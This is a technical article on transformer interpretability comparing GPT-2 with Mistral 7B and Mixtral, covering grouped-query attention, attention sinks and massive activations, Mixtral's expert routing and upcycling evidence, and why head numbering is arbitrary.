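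An exact match is impossible because separate keys and values need more parameters. Giving Mistral 7B 32 KV heads per layer instead of eight would add about 800 million. The experimenter has to either accept a larger multi-head model or shrink it elsewhere, and ideally would try both.

The closest existing models may be those in *Memory Attention* (2026), which tests an addition to the attention mechanism. Its multi-head and grouped-query models were trained on the same text and have 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 query heads, but they have 16 and eight KV heads respectively. This is nearly the right design, but each group has only two query heads, compared with Mistral's four, and the paper doesn't compare the models' circuits. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared circuits in a matched pair.

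*Virtual Head Attention* (2026) says that making more query heads share each KV head reduces the diversity of attention. If that is true of Mistral, the attention maps of query heads that share a KV head should resemble each other more than they resemble those of other heads in the same layer. Anyone who can run Mistral could check this on a few hundred short texts, without any new training. The check would show only whether grouped heads are similar, not whether a multi-head version of Mistral would have had more varied attention maps.

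### Drawing and counting heads in groups

For Mistral and Mixtral, it is best to draw all 32 maps in a layer in eight rows of four, so that each row shows one KV group. Drawing only eight maps per layer would hide real differences between heads that share keys.

Some software does merge the maps. *LouisKV* (2025) averages the attention weights of the query heads in each group to decide which stored keys and values to fetch. This makes sense for managing memory because, as *PeekKV* (2026) explains, a model can discard a stored key and value only when no query head in the group needs them. But the average describes the individual heads poorly. In the example with "The cat sat", heads A and B average to weights of about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which matches neither head's pattern.

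Labels for whole groups have the same drawback. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) averages a score over the query heads in a group and gives them all one label. If one head in a group of four scores 0.9 on an induction test and the other three score 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the induction head is not counted.

A count should therefore start with query heads, each tested separately, and also include the number of KV groups with at least one head that passes. Mistral and Llama each have eight retrieval heads, or 0.8% of their query heads. Mistral's eight come from four KV groups and Llama's from seven, which is 1.6% and 2.7% of the 256 groups in each model. In GPT-2 the two counts are always equal, because every head is its own group.

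The second count also helps prevent overconfidence, because four heads that share keys aren't four independent findings. A statistical test should therefore sample whole groups instead of single heads. Otherwise, the four heads in layer 18 could make retrieval look more widespread in Mistral than it is.

Experiments that remove heads need to state whether they remove query heads or KV heads. In Mistral, zeroing a KV head's values also zeroes the output of the four query heads that share it. A researcher can remove a single query head by deleting its output before the model adds it to the residual stream, because the attention layer's output is an exact sum over query heads. Gema and colleagues instead replace one head's query with its average over a sample of texts. This leaves the shared keys and values unchanged, so the other heads in the group work as before.

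Tracing routes through the model requires the same care. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues could change the information reaching one induction head's keys. In Mistral, four heads share each key, so changing a key affects the maps of all four unless the researcher gives the target head its own copy of the keys.

Researchers can also study the shared keys and values directly. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath et al., 2025) examined the value vectors that three grouped-query models compute for parts of an image. The values alone contained enough information to pick out objects. In the model the paper describes in most detail, this ability grew over roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then fell. The KV head is the natural unit for studying what information is available to copy, and Mistral has 256 KV heads to examine, compared with 1,024 query heads.

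### What Mistral AI uses now

Mistral AI's newer large models no longer divide heads into KV groups. According to Raschka, Mistral Small 3.1 used grouped-query attention, but Mistral Small 4 uses multi-head latent attention, as do Large 3 and Large 4. This design compresses each token into one short vector and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page lists Large 4 as its replacement, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Large 4's weights have been available since 29 October 2026.

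Heads in these models can have different keys and values, but everything they read has to fit in the compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads in a small model of this type, all in layer 12, and suggests that the shared vector encourages such heads to form in one layer. This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence is five heads in a single model. Large 4 also selects which earlier tokens to attend to and reuses selections across layers, so its attention maps can have blank areas that depend on the text, unlike the fixed blank areas produced by Mistral 7B's sliding window.

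## Why does so much attention land on the first token or a full stop?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In GPT-2 small, the first token is a sink, and it received 57% of all attention in Vig and Belinkov's sentences. Mistral and Mixtral also have sinks, but theirs can be a full stop, so a researcher who ignores only the first column of a Mistral attention map may leave the sink in.

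Sinks affect most heads in both families. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran 64-token texts through several models and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. These made up 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 97% in Mistral 7B.

### A head can't attend to nothing

Every row of an attention map must sum to 1, so a head that completes acronyms still has to distribute all of its attention in a sentence without acronyms. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this rule as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. If the head spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, it would write the average of 1,000 unrelated value vectors into the residual stream. It can instead put most of its attention on a sink token whose value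 vector adds little. To get 0.85 of the attention against 1,000 other tokens with equal scores, the sink needs a score about 8.6 higher than theirs.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training small models with different attention formulas. With softmax, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the row sum to 1, cut the share to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but made the rows sum to 1 again, the share rose to 30%. All three models predicted text about equally well. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%. The sum-to-one rule therefore seems to be at least part of the cause, although nobody has retrained GPT-2 XL or Mistral in this way.

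### From one huge number to a dark column

The rule explains why a head needs somewhere to put spare attention, but not how hundreds of heads come to choose the same token. The usual explanation starts with a massive activation, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define loosely as a number in the residual stream that is larger than 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In Mixtral, the largest was 7,100 and the median was 0.3. The chain has four steps:

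1. An early feed-forward layer adds the huge number to one token's vector. In Mistral and Mixtral, this happens in the second layer.
2. The number stays in the residual stream almost to the end, because later layers only add to the stream.
3. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the token's vector by a measure of its overall size. The huge number dominates that measure, so everything else in the vector shrinks to almost nothing. What remains is nearly the same whatever the word was.
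4. The head computes the token's key and value from this nearly constant vector. The key points in a similar direction to most queries, so it gets a high score. The value is short, so the head adds little when it attends there.

For step 3, suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in a Mixtral vector is 7,100 and all the others are 0.3. RMSNorm divides each number by the root mean square, which is about 111, so the 7,100 becomes 64 and each 0.3 becomes 0.003. Without the 7,100, each 0.3 would have become 1. An activation of 700 would also become 64, so a massive activation ten times larger doesn't make a sink ten times stronger.

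Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vectors are short and its value vectors especially short in both GPT-2 Large and Mistral 7B. The high attention scores must therefore come from the keys' direction, so the last step of the chain looks alike in the two families.

Massive activations also affect how well a model performs. When Sun and colleagues set the few massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no damage. Replacing the massive activations with their average over many texts also did no damage, which is good evidence that they hold a constant rather than information about the text.

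### Two accounts of Mistral's sink

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in all three models. In GPT-2, they appeared only on the starting token. In Mistral and Mixtral, they also appeared on delimiters, such as full stops, commas and line breaks, and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In texts of 4,096 tokens, most of the affected tokens in Mixtral came early.

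Mistral and Mixtral both have a massive activation in dimension 2,070 of the residual stream's 4,096. Mixtral has massive activations in only two dimensions, so the probability of a match by chance is about 1 in 2,000. Sun and colleagues take the match as a sign that Mistral AI may have fine-tuned Mixtral from Mistral.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, reached a different result for Mistral's first token. They ran a short text with the BOS token in various places and looked at the residual stream after layer 16 and the attention in layer 17:

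| BOS token | Tokens with massive activations in Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| none | the first full stop |
| at the start | BOS only |
| in the middle or at the end, after the first full stop | the first full stop and BOS |

Attention followed the massive activations in each case. Mixtral behaved the same way, with activations about ten times larger.

The causal mask explains part of this table. A full stop can't attend to later tokens, so a BOS token placed after it can't remove its massive activation. But a BOS token at the start does remove it, so the full stop's vector must already depend on earlier tokens when it reaches the second feed-forward layer. Information about those tokens can only have arrived through attention in the first two layers.

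### Does BOS explain the disagreement?

The two groups agree that delimiters can be sinks in Mistral and that a BOS token at the start attracts massive activations. They disagree about the first word of a text without BOS. Sun and colleagues list the starting token as a sink in Mistral, while Oh and colleagues found nothing unusual there.

A difference in BOS settings doesn't explain this. Sun and colleagues switched BOS off in all their main experiments. When they switched it on in a separate test, some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the BOS token, which fits what Oh and colleagues saw. Both groups also used the first version of Mistral 7B.

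The evidence in *House of Cards* is also inconsistent. An appendix on the early layers lists both the first word, "Summer", and the first full stop as sinks in Mistral and Mixtral. Perhaps only some first words trigger a massive activation. The amount of text could matter too, since Sun and colleagues used 100 long sequences to locate massive activations, while Oh and colleagues illustrated their result with a short example.

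A larger test favours Oh and colleagues. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, used the same cut-off of 0.3 on 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens:

| Heads with a sink on the first token | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% |

So the first word is rarely a strong sink in Mistral v0.3. The word could still have a massive activation in some texts and share the attention with a full stop, since the measure doesn't count a head that gives 0.25 to each. The 97% that Gu and colleagues report for the first version is harder to reconcile with this if they left out BOS, as they must have done in a related test on repeated tokens. Someone could settle this by running the first version on a few hundred texts without BOS and recording which tokens have massive activations.

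Mistral's sink probably moves rather than disappears when BOS is missing. Peng and colleagues found that Mistral predicted text slightly better without BOS, with a loss of 2.39 compared with 2.44 (lower is better). But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with BOS always in first place lose their sink and perform much worse when BOS is missing. If Mistral had lost its sink, it would probably have performed much worse too.

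Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on BOS to its sliding window. As the window moves along a long training text, the first position falls outside it, so the model is less likely to learn a sink there. But Gu and colleagues trained small models with a sliding window, and these still put a sink on the first token when tested without BOS, unless the window was very small. The explanation also fits v0.3 poorly, because v0.2 had already dropped the window, though v0.3 could have inherited the dependence from an earlier version. Training with BOS always in first position could produce the same dependence without a window, and this seems at least as likely.

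### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to three parts of the model. The first is the query bias, a constant that each head adds to every query. It contributes this term to the attention score of token j:

b_Q · (xⱼ W_K)

where b_Q is the query bias, xⱼ the vector of token j and W_K the key matrix. The term doesn't depend on which token is attending. If it is large for one token, it raises that token's score in every row, and the map has a dark column.

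The first feed-forward layer turns the position vector for position 1 into a vector with three very large values, in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 of 768. The key matrices of later layers turn these values into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, which gives the first token a large attention score.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 extracts from English sentences, mathematics problems and computer code, each 40 tokens long. They measured how much attention the second half of each extract gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh of the 12 layers:

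| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the processed vectors for positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward layer | 0.035 |
| Swap the original position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
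| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three huge numbers | 0.367 |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 |

The first token's position vector accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the token's identity makes almost no difference. The two swaps show that later layers rely on the position vector after the first feed-forward layer has processed it. This account is incomplete, though, because almost half of the attention sink remains without any query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute.

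Gu and colleagues had already found the same dependence on position in GPT-2 XL. On texts that repeat a single token, 62% of heads had a sink on the first copy. After they swapped the position vectors for positions 1 and 5, only 1.4% had a sink on the first copy and 58% had one on the fifth.

### Why Mistral needs a different route

Mistral can't use GPT-2's circuit because it has neither query biases nor position vectors. The two models arrive at a similar dark column from different starting points:

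| | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the sink token | being in first position | being BOS, or otherwise usually the first delimiter |
| Where the massive activation appears | first feed-forward layer | second feed-forward layer |
| Why most queries match its key | largely a learned query bias | no published explanation |
| Text of one repeated token, without BOS | sink on the first copy in 62% of heads (XL) | no heads with a sink on the first copy |

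The position encoding explains the last row. In Mistral, copies of the same token start with identical vectors, because RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. Each copy attends only to identical value vectors, so it gets the same result however it distributes its attention. Gu and colleagues prove that the vectors then stay identical through every layer. If one copy has a massive activation, they all do, and none stands out. In GPT-2, the copies differ from the start because each position adds its own vector.

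The third row lacks an explanation, but Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a model without query biases could get the same effect from a part of the residual stream that is constant across tokens. The query matrix would turn this part into something like a bias. They didn't test the idea on Mistral.

Peng and colleagues found another route in Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, where the output of the attention heads distinguishes the first token from later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is a single value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, and the result is shorter because the vectors point in different directions. The average length after the first layer's attention falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at token 64, and the feed-forward layers amplify this difference into a massive activation. Mistral's causal mask produces the same asymmetry,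 but according to Peng and colleagues' figures, Mistral v0.3 hardly uses it.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that an earlier explanation of massive activations holds for only a few models. The same kind of sink therefore appears in GPT-2, Mistral and Mixtral, but the circuit behind it in GPT-2 differs from that in the other two. Deleting query biases removes the sink in GPT-2, but this experiment has no equivalent in Mistral.

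### What are sinks for?

One view is that a sink lets a head do nothing, which researchers call a no-op, when it finds no relevant token. A second view, from Sun and colleagues, is that the model uses the sink to add a useful constant, or fixed bias. In Llama 2 7B, they found that what heads copy from the sink tokens is nearly identical for all later tokens and similar from text to text.

The two views make different predictions about what could replace a sink. If models need a no-op, an artificial token with a learned key and a value of zero should be enough. If they need a constant, a learned value should matter. Several training experiments bear on this:

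- Sun and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value. The massive activations disappeared, and the model predicted text equally well. This fits both views.
- Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. In 73% of heads the sink moved to this key, and none had one on the first token.
- When they fixed the value at increasingly large non-zero vectors, the sink moved back to the first token.
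- Adding only a learned constant to each head's output removed neither the massive activations in Sun and colleagues' model nor the sinks in Gu and colleagues'.

These results favour the no-op view. The last result is a particular problem for the fixed-bias view, since a model that can add a constant directly shouldn't need a sink to do it. Sun and colleagues also tried adding a key and value both fixed at zero, and massive activations remained, so the key apparently has to be learnable. But all of these models were small, and a large model could use its sinks both as a no-op and as a fixed bias.

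A third view explains why it would be useful for a head to do nothing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and too much averaging makes their vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring paints until they become one colour. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks prevent this over-mixing, because a head that attends to the first token leaves the other vectors largely unchanged. This is compatible with the no-op view, since it explains why heads that can switch off would help the network as a whole. The same paper's experiments with BOS show which token the models use for this purpose, but the results would be the same if the no-op had some other benefit.

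Some researchers doubt that sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions a study that treats the sink as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that affects the output.

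In these models, the causal mask limits which sink tokens can store information about the text. A BOS token at the start can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text and can't store anything about the words that follow. A full stop that acts as Mistral's sink could store information about the words before it. In all three models, the amount of attention a head gives to BOS varies with the text, so that amount can still be informative.

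### Removing the sink from a map

When a sink takes most of the attention, the rest of the map is too pale to read. The usual remedy is to delete the sink's column and divide what remains in each row by its total:

a′ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (1 − aᵢₛ)

where s is the sink. This gives exactly the weights that the softmax would produce if a mask blocked the sink in that head and nothing else changed. Here are three invented heads, each with its row for "sat":

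| | BOS | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head C | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Head D | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Head E | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| **All three after rescaling** | – | **0.20** | **0.60** | **0.20** |

For head C, the remaining total is 0.15, and 0.09 / 0.15 is 0.60. Rescaling shows that head C gives "cat" three times as much attention as each of the other two words, which is hard to see next to a cell of 0.85. But it also makes the three heads look identical, so the map no longer shows whether a head was active at all. Head D copies 0.57 of the value for "cat", more than six times as much as head C, and head E is almost inactive.

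A rescaled map should therefore be shown with the amount of attention left after removing the sink, here 0.15, 0.95 and 0.005. These amounts are only a rough guide to activity, because the length of the value vectors matters too.

The same problem affects averages over many rows. Suppose a head has 0.001 left in one row, all of it on the previous token, and 0.9 in another row, none of it on the previous token. Averaging the rescaled rows gives the previous token 50% of the attention. Summing the original weights before dividing gives 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.1%. Vig and Belinkov's formula for distance uses the second method, which is safer because rows where the head was nearly inactive hardly affect the result.

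It is best to leave out the row for BOS and the row after it. The BOS row has nothing left to rescale. In the next row, the only remaining token is the attending token itself, so its weight is always 1.

In Mistral without a BOS token, deleting the first column would usually remove an ordinary word and leave the sink on the full stop. Deleting the full stop's column would remove the sink, but also any attention a head gives the full stop because it marks the end of a sentence. With a BOS token, a researcher can delete the sink without losing any of the text.

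### A rule for BOS

When comparing these models, researchers should start every text with exactly one BOS token. For GPT-2, they have to add it by hand unless their software already does. It hardly changes the strength of GPT-2's sink, because the sink depends on position, but it moves the sink off the first real word. Accidental duplicates should also be avoided, since Mistral's loss rose from 2.44 to 2.91 when Peng and colleagues repeated the token eight times at the start of texts.

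Starting the text with a BOS token can change the conclusion about a whole model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models with BOS, and none without it. Published results that don't state whether BOS was used are therefore poor evidence about where a model's sinks are.

Fine-tuning can move sinks too. Sun and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral no longer has massive activations on line breaks, so comparisons should use only base models. Texts should also fit within the first Mistral 7B's 4,096-token window. Any text within GPT-2's 1,024-token limit will fit unless Mistral's tokenizer splits it into more than four times as many tokens.

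## Do Mixtral's experts change its attention?

Mixtral's experts can affect attention only indirectly, by changing the residual stream that later layers receive. One of its 256 experts is known to matter a great deal, because it produces the massive activation linked to Mixtral's attention sink. The effect of the others on attention is unknown. Weight comparisons make it very likely that Mixtral started as a copy of Mistral 7B, so it isn't an independent test of findings about Mistral.

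### One token through one layer

Suppose that Mixtral is processing "The cat sat". In each layer, the vector for "sat" goes through four steps:

1. The 32 query heads compute their attention maps, and the model adds their outputs to the vector.
2. The router normalises the updated vector and multiplies it by a matrix of 4,096 by 8 numbers, which gives one score per expert.
3. The router keeps the two highest scores and applies a softmax to them. If expert 2 scores 1.5 and expert 5 scores 0.5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.
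4. Experts 2 and 5 each process the same vector. The model adds 0.73 of the first output and 0.27 of the second to the residual stream.

In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the output for a vector x is

y = Σᵢ Softmax(Top2(x W_g))ᵢ · SwiGLUᵢ(x)

where W_g is the router's matrix and SwiGLUᵢ is expert i. Top2 replaces the six lower scores with minus infinity, so their weights become zero, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. The router chooses separately for every token in every layer. "Cat" may go to different experts from "sat", and "sat" may go to a different pair in the next layer.

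Mixtral's attention layers have no experts, so every token uses all of their parameters. They contain about 1.3 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters, exactly as many as Mistral 7B's attention layers.

Each Mixtral layer computes its attention maps before its router chooses experts. The first layer's maps therefore can't depend on any expert, and the last layer's experts can't affect any map of the same text. An expert in any earlier layer changes only the vector of the token it is processing, and later layers compute that token's query, key and value from the changed vector. The query affects the token's row in the map, the key affects its column, and the value affects what other tokens copy from it.

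Mistral's single feed-forward network influences later attention by the same route, but in Mixtral the influence can change abruptly. If the second and third experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the vector can change which one is used. In the example, a different network would then supply the 0.27 share.

Expert routing complicates path patching because changing one head's output may send tokens to different experts in later layers. The result then mixes the head's own effect with the effect of the new experts. A researcher can separate the two by running the experiment twice, once with the original routing held fixed and once with the routing recomputed.

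### What does the router follow?

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialise in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They ran Mixtral on parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts, and counted how often the router chose each expert in layers 0, 15 and 31. The distribution of choices was very similar for scientific papers, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of artificial maths questions.

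The form of the text seemed to matter more. In sample passages, the tokens that make up "self" in Python or "Question" in English often went to the same expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. These are examples from a few passages, but Jiang and colleagues also measured how often neighbouring tokens share experts, across eight kinds of text:

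| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 46% |
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

The chance figures assume that the router uses all eight experts equally. Uneven use would raise them, but they would reach 28% only if use were very uneven, for example if one expert were the first choice for about half of all tokens. So neighbouring tokens probably tend to share experts in layer 15.

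Attention may be part of the reason. By layer 15, it has mixed information from the surrounding text into each token's vector, and neighbouring tokens share most of that text. If so, attention and routing influence each other, though this experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Later research on other models is mixed. According to *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024), studies of OpenMoE and OLMoE found that the same token often goes to the same expert regardless of context. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that neither subject nor syntax fully describes what experts do. It found that they often perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

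### Is Mixtral an independent test?

Mistral AI doesn't say in its paper or launch announcement which weights Mixtral started from. Jiang and colleagues write in the paper that Mixtral's training data had a much larger share of multilingual text than Mistral 7B's. In the announcement of 11 December 2023, Mistral AI says it trained the experts and routers simultaneously, but it could have done that starting from either random weights or Mistral 7B.

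*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral as derived from Mistral-7B-v0.2, "presumably via sparse upcycling". Version 0.2 is a plausible parent because it has the same rotation base as Mixtral and no sliding window, but this doesn't rule out v0.1. Wu and colleagues also found that the two models have similar retrieval heads, which suggests that they are related.

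The experts in an upcycled model start out identical and, according to *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), become different because the router sends them different tokens. Mixtral's formula suits such a start well because it applies the softmax after selecting two experts, so their weights sum to 1. If all eight experts are identical, the weighted sum of the two chosen experts' outputs is exactly what the original network would have produced. If the softmax ran over all eight scores before the selection, the two weights would sum to less than 1 and the output would shrink. But developers can also use Mixtral's formula when they train from scratch, so it is only weak evidence that Mixtral was upcycled.

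The weights themselves are much stronger evidence. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, turned each feed-forward matrix into one long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists. A value of 1 means that two lists are identical apart from scale, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, provide a useful yardstick with a tool that compares samples of two models' weights:

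| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with its weights rounded, and the original | 0.998 |
| A Mixtral expert and Mistral 7B's feed-forward network | about 0.6 |
| Two Mixtral experts in the same layer | mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| Rounded Mistral 7B and an unrelated model of the same shape | 0.003 |
| Two experts in Grok-1, or two routed experts in DeepSeekMoE | close to 0 |

The developers of Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE trained them from scratch. A similarity of 0.6 across 59 million numbers per matrix can't be a coincidence.

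The two Mixtral rows are also consistent with each other. Suppose eight copies of one network drift away from it in unrelated directions until each has a similarity of 0.6 to the original. Any two copies then have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to each other, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues found. The experts resemble Mistral's network more than they resemble one another, as we would expect if each started as a copy of it.

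The order of the neurons also suggests that Mixtral's experts have a common origin. Shuffling the neurons in a feed-forward network doesn't change what it computes, so two networks with separate origins would not be expected to have matching orders. Lo and colleagues rearranged the neurons in Mixtral's experts to make the experts match as closely as possible. This raised the similarity by only about 0.001, because the neurons were already mostly in matching order. In Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE, the best match had no relation to the original order, and even then the similarity was only around 0.01.

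Sun and colleagues found that both models also have a massive activation in dimension 2,070 of the residual stream. Oh and colleagues later listed the feed-forward neurons with the largest activations for a BOS token in the second layer, where the massive activations first appear. The top neuron is number 7,310 of 14,336 in both Mistral 7B and the Mixtral expert they examined. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 14,336. They compiled the list for another purpose and don't present it as evidence of shared ancestry, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

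Mixtral's experts therefore almost certainly come from Mistral 7B or a very similar model. The evidence that Mixtral's attention heads do too is less direct. Upcycling normally starts from the original model's attention weights, but Lo and colleagues compared only experts and routers. Calculating the same similarity for the query, key, value and output matrices, which have identical shapes in the two models, could settle the question. A value near zero in every layer would refute the idea that Mixtral inherited its heads.

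Mixtral has also changed a lot since the copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, fine-tuned versions of the same base model typically have similarities of 0.99 or more, far above 0.6. If Mixtral's attention weights changed by a similar amount, a head that behaves the same in Mistral and Mixtral has kept its behaviour through long further training and the switch to experts. But this doesn't show that a model trained from scratch would learn the same head, so the comparison with GPT-2 still rests on two independent cases.

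### The expert behind the sink

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, examined where massive activations come from in models with experts. They recorded each expert's largest output and called those with extreme outputs, in the layers where massive activations form, "super experts". Mixtral has only one, expert 3 in layer 1 (both counted from zero). In the instruction-tuned version, its largest output was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next-highest expert. The base model has the same super expert, which stayed the same on web pages, Chinese exam questions, maths problems and code.

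To find out how much this expert matters, Su and colleagues skipped it whenever the router selected it. They compared the result with skipping a random expert, either anywhere in the model or in the same layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Change to Mixtral | Average accuracy on nine tests | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.84% | 3.84 |
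| Skip the super expert | 49.38% | 6.23 |
| Skip a random expert | 67.82% | 3.86 |
| Skip a random expert in the same layer | 67.68% | 3.85 |

Accuracy fell most on school maths problems, from 57.3% to 24.3%, and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage, from 85.0% to 75.7%. The last row of the table is a control, which shows that losing just any expert in such an early layer isn't enough to cause the damage.

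Su and colleagues measured the loss of sink attention only in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 6,144 experts. Skipping its three super experts removed the massive activations and cut attention to the first token by roughly 90% or more across its layers. Mixtral's sink may well collapse in the same way, since its massive activations also come from a super expert, but the drop in Mixtral's accuracy doesn't show whether it does. The two models also differ in that Qwen's massive activation builds up over three layers, while Mixtral's appears in one.

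Oh and colleagues examine Mixtral's router and find that, for a BOS token, it gives nearly all the probability to a single expert in the layer where the massive activation forms. They call it expert 4 in layer 2, and it is almost certainly the one Su and colleagues call expert 3 in layer 1. Su and colleagues count from zero, since their lists for other models include an expert 0, while Oh and colleagues count layers from one. Oh and colleagues don't state how they number experts, but if they also start from one, the two labels match. Otherwise, two experts in that layer would have to produce massive activations, and Su and colleagues found only one.

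A BOS token at the start has the same vector in every text, so the router must always send it to the same two experts. The sink on BOS therefore doesn't depend on how the later tokens are routed. Without BOS, Mixtral's sink is usually the first full stop. That token would presumably have to reach the super expert to get its massive activation, so the router would help determine where the sink is. Recording the experts chosen for full stops in texts without BOS would be an easy way to check this.

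Mixtral seems to have inherited its sink mechanism from Mistral and kept it in one of its eight experts. Mistral, which has no router, produces its massive activation in the same layer and with the same neuron number. But Mixtral withstands damage better. Oh and colleagues found that disabling the five neurons with the largest activations severely disrupted Mistral, whereas Mixtral's performance dropped considerably only when they disabled 50 in the super expert.

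### Do attention patterns vary with the chosen experts?

None of these studies tests whether a token's attention pattern depends on which experts processed it. Lo and colleagues' results suggest that an effect is most likely to come from the experts in the 22nd to 27th layers. When they ran all eight experts on the same input, the outputs differed more in those layers than in the last two, where many of the similarities were above 0.8 and swapping one expert for another should change little. The 22nd to 27th layers also have several attention layers after them that their outputs could affect.

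An experiment could force one token to use its third-ranked expert instead of its second and compare the attention maps in later layers. It would need a control that changes that token's vector by the same amount in a random direction, because any disturbance might alter the maps a little.

A less demanding approach is to record the chosen experts alongside the maps. This means storing two numbers per token in each layer, or about 2 MB for a text of 32,768 tokens, compared with 2.2 TB for the maps. A researcher could then check whether a head attends differently when the same word has gone through different experts. Comparing different words wouldn't work, because routing depends partly on the token and their maps would differ anyway. But the context would still vary between occurrences of the same word, so only the forced swap could show that the experts cause the difference.

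The super expert also needs a more targeted test. Su and colleagues skipped it for every token routed to it, including ordinary words. Skipping it only for the sink token, and measuring both attention and accuracy, would show whether Mixtral loses accuracy because the sink is missing or because it lacks the expert's other functions.

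## How can 144 heads in 12 layers be compared with 1,024 in 32?

A researcher can't pair the heads of GPT-2 small with those of Mistral by number, because head numbers are arbitrary. Pairing layers by relative depth works only roughly. Pairing heads whose attention patterns look alike is more informative, as is checking how closely heads match when two models differ only in their random starting values.

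### Why head numbers are arbitrary

A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads makes no difference. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 5, and the output matrix multiplies them by 2 and −1. The layer then adds 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1 to the residual stream. Swapping the heads along with their output weights gives 5 × (−1) + 3 × 2, which is also 1.

Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, write the same argument for a whole layer. Let Z hold the results of all the heads, joined end to end, and let W_O be the output matrix. P is a matrix that reorders the blocks of Z, one block per head. Then

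Z W_O = (Z P)(Pᵀ W_O)

because P multiplied by its transpose Pᵀ gives the identity matrix. P reorders the heads' results, Pᵀ reorders the matching rows of the output matrix, and the layer computes exactly what it did before. Each layer can have its own order.

The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be put in 12! (about 479 million) orders without changing the layer's output. Training starts from random weights, so chance decides which number an induction head gets. Even if every head in one model had an exact counterpart in the same layer of another, on average only one head per layer would have the same number as its counterpart, whether the layer had 12 heads or 32.

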